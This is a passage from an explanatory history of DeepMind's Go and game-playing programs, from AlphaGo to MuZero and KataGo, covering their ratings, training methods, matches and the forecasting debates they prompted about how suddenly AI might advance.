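| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |

Versions of AlphaGo without the policy network used priors from a simpler, pattern-based policy. For comparison, the Go programs Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi were rated 1,929, 1,888 and 1,298 respectively.

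Search was essential to AlphaGo's strength. Without it, the imitation policy rated almost 1,400 points below the complete program. Judging by its record against the imitation policy, the improved policy would rate perhaps 240 points higher, still below Crazy Stone. Search with simple patterns and rollouts did no better than the imitation policy alone. But the imitation policy, search and rollouts together reached 2,416, almost 500 points above any earlier program in the tournament.

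That version used no reinforcement learning, because its policy network and rollout policy were both trained on human games. Reinforcement learning entered the finished program only through the value network, which added 474 points. Probably not all of that gain came from reinforcement learning, since a value network trained on games played by the imitation policy would have supplied some of it. Still, the 474 points made the difference between a very strong amateur and a professional, on a scale where the European champion, Fan Hui, is rated 2,908.

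The contribution of the human games is harder to determine, because every version used them and even the self-play began from the imitation policy. DeepMind settled the question only in 2017, with AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games. The paper does show how much the policy network gained from hand-designed inputs, such as how many stones a move would capture. When both networks guided the search, one that received only the stones and the order of recent moves won 34 per cent of its games against the standard one, which corresponds to a rating about 115 points lower.

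Dean agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", in the sense that it combined existing methods with careful engineering at very large scale. The ratings fit that view, since each part on its own was weaker than the best existing programs. AlphaGo's strength came from combining the parts so that they made up for each other's weaknesses.

### Hardware

The single-machine version ran 40 search threads on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs. The distributed version kept the tree on one machine and sent rollouts and network evaluations to others, using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in all. Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs and Zen had 8, so part of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware, but not most of it. With one GPU instead of eight, the single-machine version's rating fell to 2,181, still about 250 points above Crazy Stone.

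More hardware brought smaller and smaller gains. The distributed version used 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine and won 77 per cent of the games between them. Its rating of 3,140 was 250 points higher, a gain about half as large as that from the value network. Increasing the hardware to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs added only 28 more points.

A later version played Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it trained over several months and ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips Google had designed for neural networks. They rate it at 3,739, against 3,144 for the version that played Fan Hui. Since extra hardware had almost stopped helping, most of the roughly 600-point gain probably came from better networks.

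### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015 and won all five formal games, one by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before, and many had thought this was at least ten years away, though forecasters later disputed how far ahead of the trend it was. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with only 30 seconds per move. In the formal match AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it used its networks to choose which moves to examine and to judge more accurately who was ahead.

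Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, was a far stronger opponent. AlphaGo played him in Seoul in March 2016 and won by four games to one.

The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the right side of the board. Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would have played there. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes and went on to lose the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

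Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this estimate came from the imitation policy, so it measures how unusual the move was among strong human players, not how good it was. AlphaGo played the move anyway, which shows that it was not just copying people. Under the published selection rule, a low prior probability from the imitation policy delays the search from trying a move but does not exclude it. With the rule's constant set to 5, an unvisited move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 visits to other moves, and 0.5 after a million. Once the search has tried the move, evaluations from the value network and the rollouts can outweigh the prior learned from human games.

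In the fourth game this worked against AlphaGo. Lee's move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones, and Google put the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000 as well. The search uses the same priors to predict the opponent's replies, so it had probably visited this one very few times. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed at about 70 per cent just after the move and then collapsed, and it eventually resigned. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the team looked for bugs and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, attributed the failure to Lee's clever move.

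The loss showed that a program could be stronger overall than the best human player and still misjudge a position badly. Ordinary games rarely expose such weaknesses, because few opponents will make the necessary move. Between games, Lee could study AlphaGo's play and try a different approach, but AlphaGo could not learn from the loss by itself, because the search does not change the networks' weights.

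### A slightly different Go

Nearly every game of Go reaches positions no one has seen before, and AlphaGo played most of them very well. Like TD-Gammon's success in backgammon, this is generalisation within a single game. AlphaGo's search also relied on the rules of Go, which provide a perfect model of the game. Google wrote after the match that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full, flexible range of human intellectual abilities.

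Even a small change to the rules would have caused AlphaGo trouble, because DeepMind trained its value network on games with a komi of 7.5 points. Silver and colleagues therefore kept the komi at 7.5 when they tested AlphaGo in handicap games, contrary to the usual practice. AlphaGo gave its opponents four stones and still won 77 per cent of these games against Crazy Stone and 86 per cent against Zen.

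A human player who hears that the komi is now 5.5 adjusts immediately. According to the notes from the University of Alberta, all of AlphaGo's networks would have needed retraining. This may go too far for the policy network, since most good moves stay good. But the komi was not an input to the value network, so that network's estimates would still have been based on 7.5 points. The rollouts, which supplied the other half of every evaluation, could have adapted at once because they end in a finished game that the program scores by the actual rules.

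## AlphaGo Zero to MuZero, 2017–2020: removing human games and then the rules

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from self-play, without the human games used to train AlphaGo. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 2019 MuZero planned ahead without a built-in copy of the rules. Each step made the learning algorithm more general, though every game still had its own network.

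### AlphaGo Zero: a search that trains its own network

AlphaGo Zero has one network where AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. Its input is the stones on the board over the last eight positions and the colour to move, with none of AlphaGo's hand-designed features. It outputs a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v*, between −1 and 1, of the final result. The tree search is much like AlphaGo's, but without rollouts. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once, uses *p* as the priors for the moves from that position, and adds *v* to the averages along the path.

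The method relies on the search choosing better moves than the network does alone. Suppose that a position has three sensible moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search starts from these, finds that the second move leads to good positions, and ends with 20, 70 and 10 per cent of its visits on the three moves. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, so they can serve as a training target. Training repeats a loop:

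1. The program plays games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) before every move.
2. For each position it stores the visit shares π and, once the game is over, the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. It adjusts the network's weights θ so that *p* moves towards π and *v* towards *z*.
4. The better network guides the next searches, which then supply better targets.

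A new network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the best one so far. Step 3 minimises this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the player won and the network's estimate was 0.2, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the search's choices. In the example with three moves it is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value, if *p* matched π exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant, 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

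In AlphaGo's self-play training, the result of the game determined whether each move became more or less likely. AlphaGo Zero's search instead provides a separate training target for each position, so a good move can become more likely even in a lost game.

Tesauro had suggested adding artificial randomness to self-play in games without dice, and AlphaGo Zero does this in two ways. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. It also mixes random noise into the network's prior probabilities for moves in the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gave a very low probability. The search soon drops these moves if they are bad.

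### What removing the human games showed

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program played greedily for captures, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it was contesting territory and the survival of groups. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred some that were new to them. It was slow to master ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things people learn.

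After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 tensor processing units (TPUs), while the older program ran on 48.

That score reflects a change in the network as well as the removal of human games. AlphaGo Zero used a *residual* network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. When both designs were trained on the same games, the residual network was stronger than the older one by more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

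In a fairer test, Silver and colleagues kept the network design and changed only the training data. They trained a second network to predict the moves in human games from the KGS server. It was stronger at first, but the self-play program was beating it within a day. On professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves and the self-play network 49.0 per cent. But the self-play network was better at predicting who would win these games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

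AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human games were therefore unnecessary, and they may have held the program back slightly. The result soon came up in an argument between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance.

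Search, on the other hand, was still essential. The larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

### Why self-play works, and what it needs

A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the results don't help distinguish better moves from worse ones. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information. If one side wins 99 per cent of the time, the average result carries only 0.08 bits. Self-play, unlike a fixed set of human games, provides an opponent that improves along with the learner. Games therefore stay roughly even from random play to far beyond the best humans, and nobody has to choose opponents.

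This works only for certain tasks. The program needs millions of games, so it must be able to practise using few resources and start again at will. It must also work out the reward by itself, which is possible in Go because the rules determine who has won. No comparable rule determines whether an essay is good. Mathematics qualifies where software can check a formal proof, and DeepMind's later system AlphaProof made use of this.

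Self-play also requires the players' interests to conflict. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that is hard for its own copy to beat is at least closer to being hard for anyone to beat. In a cooperative task, copies can succeed by sharing a convention that others don't follow. For example, two copies of a driving program that both keep left won't collide with each other, but that doesn't prepare the program for a country where people keep right.

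Finally, AlphaGo Zero's search has to start from an exactly known position, which a poker player doesn't have because the opponent's cards are hidden. Silver and colleagues describe the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which the players' interests are directly opposed and nothing is hidden.

### AlphaZero: the same method for chess, shogi and Go

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one, and AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to get eight training positions from each one. Chess lacks the symmetry because pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero did not use it in any of the three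 games. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, and it updated a single network continually instead of testing each new version against the best so far. The settings were the same for every game except for the amount of exploration noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

Chess and shogi are harder for a convolutional network than Go is. In chess, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting position, so the same arrangement of pieces can allow different moves in different parts of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and 100 games of shogi against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, with one minute per move.

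| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs generating games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to produce as many.

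AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish's search, like that of other traditional chess programs, is based on the assumption that each side will choose the move with the best estimated outcome. If an estimate is badly wrong, this rule can carry the error back to the current position, much as DQN's use of a maximum inflated its targets. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is one reason a neural network, which occasionally makes large errors, worked better with this kind of search.

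Several chess programmers, including developers of Stockfish, objected to the conditions of the match. Stockfish had no opening book, and the fixed minute per move prevented it from saving time for difficult positions, as it normally would. It also had only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already evaluated. At 70 million positions per second, it would examine 4.2 billion in a minute, about four times the number of bytes in that memory.

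Meeting these objections could have reduced AlphaZero's lead, which was about 100 Elo points, based on a score of 64 per cent with draws counted as half. In a longer match, which DeepMind published in *Science* in 2018, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had more memory. AlphaZero's lead was smaller but still clear, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games, a score of about 57 per cent.

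AlphaZero reached the top level in three games with almost no changes to its method, which matters more for the question of new environments than the exact margin. Until then, game programmers had relied on specialised programs for chess and shogi, and Plaat considers AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. As with DQN, the same algorithm works across games, but it has to be retrained from scratch for each one.

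### MuZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator to work out which position follows each move, whereas DQN chose its actions without one but could not look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined the two approaches by having the agent learn a substitute for the simulator. MuZero has three learned functions:

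- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

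To choose an action, MuZero runs the representation function once on the current situation and then searches as AlphaZero does, with the dynamics function in place of the simulator. Suppose it has learned the corridor with squares A, B and a goal, and is in A. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0 for a step right, and a reward of 1 for a second step right from the resulting hidden state. With a discount of 0.9, MuZero calculates the value of going right as 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 before it moves.

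For training, MuZero takes sequences of real actions from stored games, applies the dynamics function five times in a row, and compares each prediction with what happened:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term inside the brackets compares the actual reward *u* with the predicted reward *r*. The other two compare the predicted value and policy with their targets, as in AlphaGo Zero. The value target *z* is the final result in board games. For Atari games, it is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, which is a longer version of the Q-learning target.

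This loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. In the corridor, the hidden state could leave out the colour of the walls, because that affects neither rewards nor good moves. Many earlier learned models were trained to predict every pixel, which uses much of the network on details that don't matter for planning. In Atari, agents that used them had done worse than agents without a model.

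DeepMind's description of MuZero as playing without knowledge of the rules is accurate only for its look-ahead search. During training, the agent still plays the real game, which enforces the rules and supplies the rewards. The game also lists the legal moves in the current position. The search has no such list deeper in the tree, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

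MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although it did less computation for each position. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than the searches in training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 57 Atari games. Its median human-normalised score was 2,041 per cent, and it beat the best earlier agent, R2D2, in 42 of the games. It used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, repeatedly reruns the search on old games with the latest network, which produces better training targets from the same experience. With 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN had, it reached a median score of 731 per cent, against 431 per cent for the best earlier agent trained on that many frames.

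Search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari scores levelled off at about 100 simulations, and it played well even with one, which means following the policy without looking ahead. Search mattered more during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a far lower score.

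A learned model extends the method to tasks for which no one can write a simulator, but it doesn't help a trained agent cope with changes. If someone moved the goal in the corridor, an agent that searches with a simulator could find the new route once the simulator was updated. MuZero would keep predicting a reward in the old place until it had trained on enough new experience. The original version also assumed that an action always has the same effect in a given state. Some later variants handle chance events, and others, such as EfficientZero, learn from much less play.

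### How much was built in?

By 2019 people no longer had to supply human games or, for the search, most of the rules, but they still supplied a good deal:

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the search | All | All | Only the legal moves in the current position |
| Simulator | For practice and search | For practice and search | For practice only |
| Representation | 19 × 19 grid of stones | A grid for each game, with extra inputs such as castling rights in chess | Similar grids for board games, the last 32 screens and actions for Atari |
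| Search procedure | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search |
| Reward | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Result of the game, or points in Atari |
| New network for each game | Go only | Yes | Yes |

The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats cognition as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would start with only a minimal algorithm and get the rest from experience. AlphaGo Zero started with tree search, convolution, the rules of Go, and the layout and symmetries of the board.

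Marcus compares this with DQN, which had no built-in rules, tree search or use of symmetries, and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He assumes that DQN could not have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaGo's success came partly from its extra built-in structure. He did not test this with an experiment, but AlphaGo Zero's loss of 2,130 points without its search supports his inference.

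Marcus also pointed out that people can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, play on a board of another size or try to lose, while each AlphaZero network worked for only one version of one game. He therefore expected the method to work for deterministic two-player games with no hidden information, and to become less effective the more a task differed from these.

One reply is that most of the built-in machinery was generic. Silver and colleagues had published a list of AlphaGo Zero's built-in knowledge, which they defined as anything someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game. By that definition, the rules and the board layout count, but tree search does not, because AlphaZero used it for all three games.

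The philosopher Cameron Buckner's account of the wider debate over innateness, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, supports this reply. He writes that empiricists such as Locke and Hume accepted that people are born with general faculties like memory and imagination. In his account, they disagreed with nativists, who believe that much of the mind is innate, about how specialised the inborn parts are. A mechanism that makes an animal's tongue dart at flies is highly specialised, while a memory that can store anything is general. Tree search is closer to the memory, and AlphaZero's input for castling rights is closer to the fly-catching mechanism.

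Marcus rejects this distinction. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he counts people who think only general machinery is innate as nativists too. To that extent, the two sides can agree about what AlphaZero contained and differ only over the label. Their substantive disagreement is about how much more structure other tasks would require.

MuZero was a test of Marcus's prediction that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either AlphaZero or DQN had. It kept tree search, which Marcus had thought of little value in Atari, and needed extra machinery to learn a model. But its search no longer needed a simulator, the most game-specific built-in component he had listed. MuZero's results did not address his point about learning new rules, which people can do from a page of instructions.

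### Cheaper training and practical uses

Within two years of AlphaZero, self-play training needed much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that also started from random play and used no human games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. This took about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth of the 74 used for ELF.

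Wu measured the contribution of each improvement by training without it for about two days and estimating how much longer the program would take to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point of the board | 1.65 |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimisations | 1.55 |
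| Long searches for some moves and short ones for the rest | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to explore, then removing the wasted visits from the training targets | 1.25 |

The largest gain came from richer feedback. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board a program misjudged, but if the program has also predicted who will own each point, its errors show where it went wrong. The techniques in the table's first and third rows use knowledge of Go and together give a speed-up of about 2.6 times. The other four are general and together give about 3.6 times. All six multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short test runs understated their value, and other differences between the two programs probably also account for some of the gap.

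KataGo also overcame a limitation of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, since a single KataGo network can play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. Marcus had doubted that AlphaZero could do this without retraining. KataGo's network receives the komi and the exact rules as inputs, and Wu varied these and the board size at random during training. Its success is therefore evidence of flexibility within a range that Wu chose in advance.

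Wu reports that several people had used the code to train from scratch to strong amateur level in days on a single GPU. The robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo and discussed the project on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, said KataGo reduced the compute needed by a factor of 40, close to Wu's figure. KataGo's developers also used the greater efficiency to build stronger programs. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its later networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as many as KataGo needed to surpass ELF.

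Outside games, researchers have applied MuZero to video compression. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), a study of what MuZero's model learns, cites work by Mandhane and colleagues on VP9, a compression format used for online video. An encoder has to choose how much data to use for each frame, and each choice affects how much is left for later frames, so planning ahead is useful. The task has no opponent, so Mandhane and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for doing better than its own earlier attempts. As in self-play, the standard it has to beat rises as it improves.

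## What AlphaGo was taken to show about the future of AI, 2014–2021

AlphaGo also became evidence in a wider argument about how suddenly AI might advance. Forecasters and AI theorists disagreed about whether Go programs had climbed from amateur to champion level over decades or in two years. Slow progress would give people warning, but a two-year climb might also happen in fields that matter far more than Go. They also disagreed about whether Go was a guide to progress in any other field.

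### How long experts expected it to take

In May 2014 *Wired* magazine asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a computer would beat a top player without a handicap. He guessed about ten years. Oremus (2016) recalls in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* that the magazine thought even this might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 17 months after the article appeared and Lee Sedol after 22 months.

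People soon treated Coulom's guess as the opinion of experts in general, but nobody had surveyed experts systematically, and some had expected the victory sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best players in four years, which was one year too early. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted that the victory would take five years at most. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom also extrapolated from the programs' progress, about one dan, or grade, per year, but estimated that the victory was about a decade away.

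Two people can extrapolate similar trends and arrive at four years or ten if they disagree about how much programs still have to improve. Go has separate dan scales for amateurs and professionals, and the nine professional grades are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a professional grade as a third of a handicap stone, which puts the top professionals level with an amateur 9 dan. A program at amateur 5 dan then has four stones to gain, which would take four years at one stone a year. Someone who counted every professional grade as a full step would put the gap at about 11 steps.

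The trend was also uncertain. Few programs played in rated tournaments before they joined online servers, so much of the early record comes from exhibition games. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals in Taiwan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, a head start of 11 stones, and two of them lost. That suggests a strength of about 6 kyu, a middling amateur level, but three games are too few to be sure. The record also mixes several national rating systems, and according to computer-go.info, the hardware varied enormously. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, less than a year before AlphaGo used more than a thousand processors to play Fan Hui.

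### How far ahead of the trend

The most careful attempt to measure AlphaGo's lead came in a written conversation in September 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Christiano and Cotra research how AI might develop and how to make it safe. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump. He took the trend in the strength of Go programs from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) and read it as about one stone a year from 1980 onwards.

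Christiano first estimated the lead at five or six years. Yudkowsky objected that stones might have been chosen as the measure in hindsight to make progress look smooth, and asked for Elo ratings instead. Christiano replied that he was already using "stone" to mean a fixed 230 Elo points, and that the graph was older than AlphaGo. But when he recalculated the lead in Elo, using a rate of about 200 points a year for earlier progress, he got a larger figure. The table applies his method to DeepMind's published ratings, with Crazy Stone's 1,929 as the 2012 level.

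| Version | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Progress in years | Years since 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because ratings based on games between related programs exaggerate differences at the top. He settled on about ten years, which he admitted was "a lot bigger than 5". When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui match in January 2016, Yudkowsky had said the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend. By these figures, his estimate was too high for the version that played Fan Hui but about right for the one that followed 21 months later.

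How unusual such a lead is depends on what one compares it with. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, measures a jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year grows by 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The group counts only jumps of ten years or more as substantial. It found them in 20 of 38 historical trends, though it had picked those trends because they looked likely to contain some. One example is nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight of explosive.

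Go is not among the group's cases, but on the figures in the table it would fall just short. The total lead reached 11 years in three steps, none of which was worth more than about six. In chess, the ratings that AI Impacts used contain no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018. The same group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a jump of just over five years in 2007, about as large as the biggest step in Go. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

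Over a longer period, the progress looks slow. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987. They passed the best players in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. But they went from strong amateur to world champion in a few years, so the same data could support claims of either slow or fast progress, depending on the part of the range considered.

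### Hardware, data and people

Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, argued soon after the Fan Hui announcement that a fair comparison had to account for the resources DeepMind had used. AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program and learned from a large collection of human games. Its team had 15 to 20 people, including experts on computer Go, while one or two people built Facebook's rival program. Brundage suggested tracking the progress of small teams with modest computers separately from that of large teams with huge ones. AlphaGo would then be the start of the record for large teams and would look less like a break from earlier progress.

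Brundage also pointed out that the older kind of program was already improving quickly as developers added neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. At a meeting about a year earlier, experts on AI for games had generally agreed that a company such as Google could speed up progress in Go if it made a serious effort. He still thought AlphaGo was impressive, and perhaps a few years early, but not the complete surprise that the press described.

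DeepMind's later results weakened two of his three corrections. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so the data had not been essential. It also needed much less hardware to play, although training still took a great deal of computation. The correction for people and effort held up better, because computer Go had been a small field and much of what happened after 2014 is what one would expect when a rich company enters one.

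AlphaGo could play at an amateur or a professional level depending on the number of processors it used, which suggested to Brundage that human players occupy a narrow band of the possible range of skill. He thought that if DeepMind had begun 10 or 20 years later, with the same algorithm and much faster computers, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. On this view, how sudden a breakthrough looks depends partly on when researchers first attempt it.

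DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had presented AlphaGo's methods as general, in contrast to Deep Blue's. Brundage agreed that deep reinforcement learning could produce many different programs with little adjustment, but he called this a general approach to building narrow systems. A general approach to building general systems would need transfer from one task to another, among other things, and had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to the Atari results or AlphaGo. In the corridor example, this is the difference between *retraining from scratch* and the other three abilities.

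AI researchers had made a similar mistake about chess. According to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, AI's founders believed that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. In 1957 one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, and the winning program could do little besides play chess.

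Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a warning sign, though he had never counted Deep Blue as one, because Deep Blue won by methods that people don't use. Strong Go players choose moves largely by intuition, and a neural network had now learned something similar, while another network design had learned to play dozens of Atari games. He inferred that human intelligence might be less complicated than people assumed, and that existing algorithms had begun to capture how it works. His claim was about what would come next, so it does not conflict with Brundage's description of what DeepMind had built. He also said to watch for a similar jump in the ability of machines to write programs.

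### What forecasters expected in Seoul

In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol. He used this as an example of how extrapolating trends can fail. Readers who looked up the records found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, AlphaGo's chance stood at 65 per cent on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64 per cent on Metaculus, a similar site. Both figures had been fairly stable until then.

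Yudkowsky replied that these sites were open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters. Some superforecasters may well have said 20 per cent. A noticeable group on Metaculus did, but more than four in five people there gave a higher figure. There is no sign that forecasters as a whole thought AlphaGo would lose.

The difference matters because Yudkowsky used the result as evidence against a whole way of forecasting. An event's surprise, measured in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability someone gave it beforehand. A fair coin landing heads is a surprise of 1 bit. At the two sites' probability of 65 per cent, AlphaGo's victory was a surprise of 0.6 bits, less than that of the coin toss. At 20 per cent, it would have been 2.3 bits, slightly more than two heads in a row.

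The news in January that AlphaGo had beaten a professional was a bigger surprise than the match. According to one reader who checked, it raised the forecast on an earlier Metaculus question, which covered only 2016, from about 20 to about 90 per cent. Someone who went from 20 to 65 per cent in January would have got 1.7 of the 2.3 bits of surprise from the news and only 0.6 from the match. A low forecast for a single year is weak evidence that people thought the goal was far away, because someone who was sure that a program would win within five years, with each year equally likely, would also have said 20 per cent.

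After the second game of the match, Yudkowsky suggested that a game involving truly superhuman play might look evenly matched to human observers until it became clear that the machine had won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game by misjudging its position. According to a note at the head of *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), this loss at least partly invalidated the argument.

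### AlphaGo Zero and the foom debate

AlphaGo Zero revived a debate from late 2008 between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into the design of minds to matter much more, and thought a single project might get far ahead of the others.

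Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the new program favoured his side of the debate with Hanson in three ways. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without it. DeepMind achieved this with a simple design, without the market in specialised components that Hanson had expected AI to need. And in about two years, programs went from never having beaten a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in the game. This happened without any program improving its own design, the part of the argument he had thought most important. He added that he had not predicted it and would have lost money betting against such speed.

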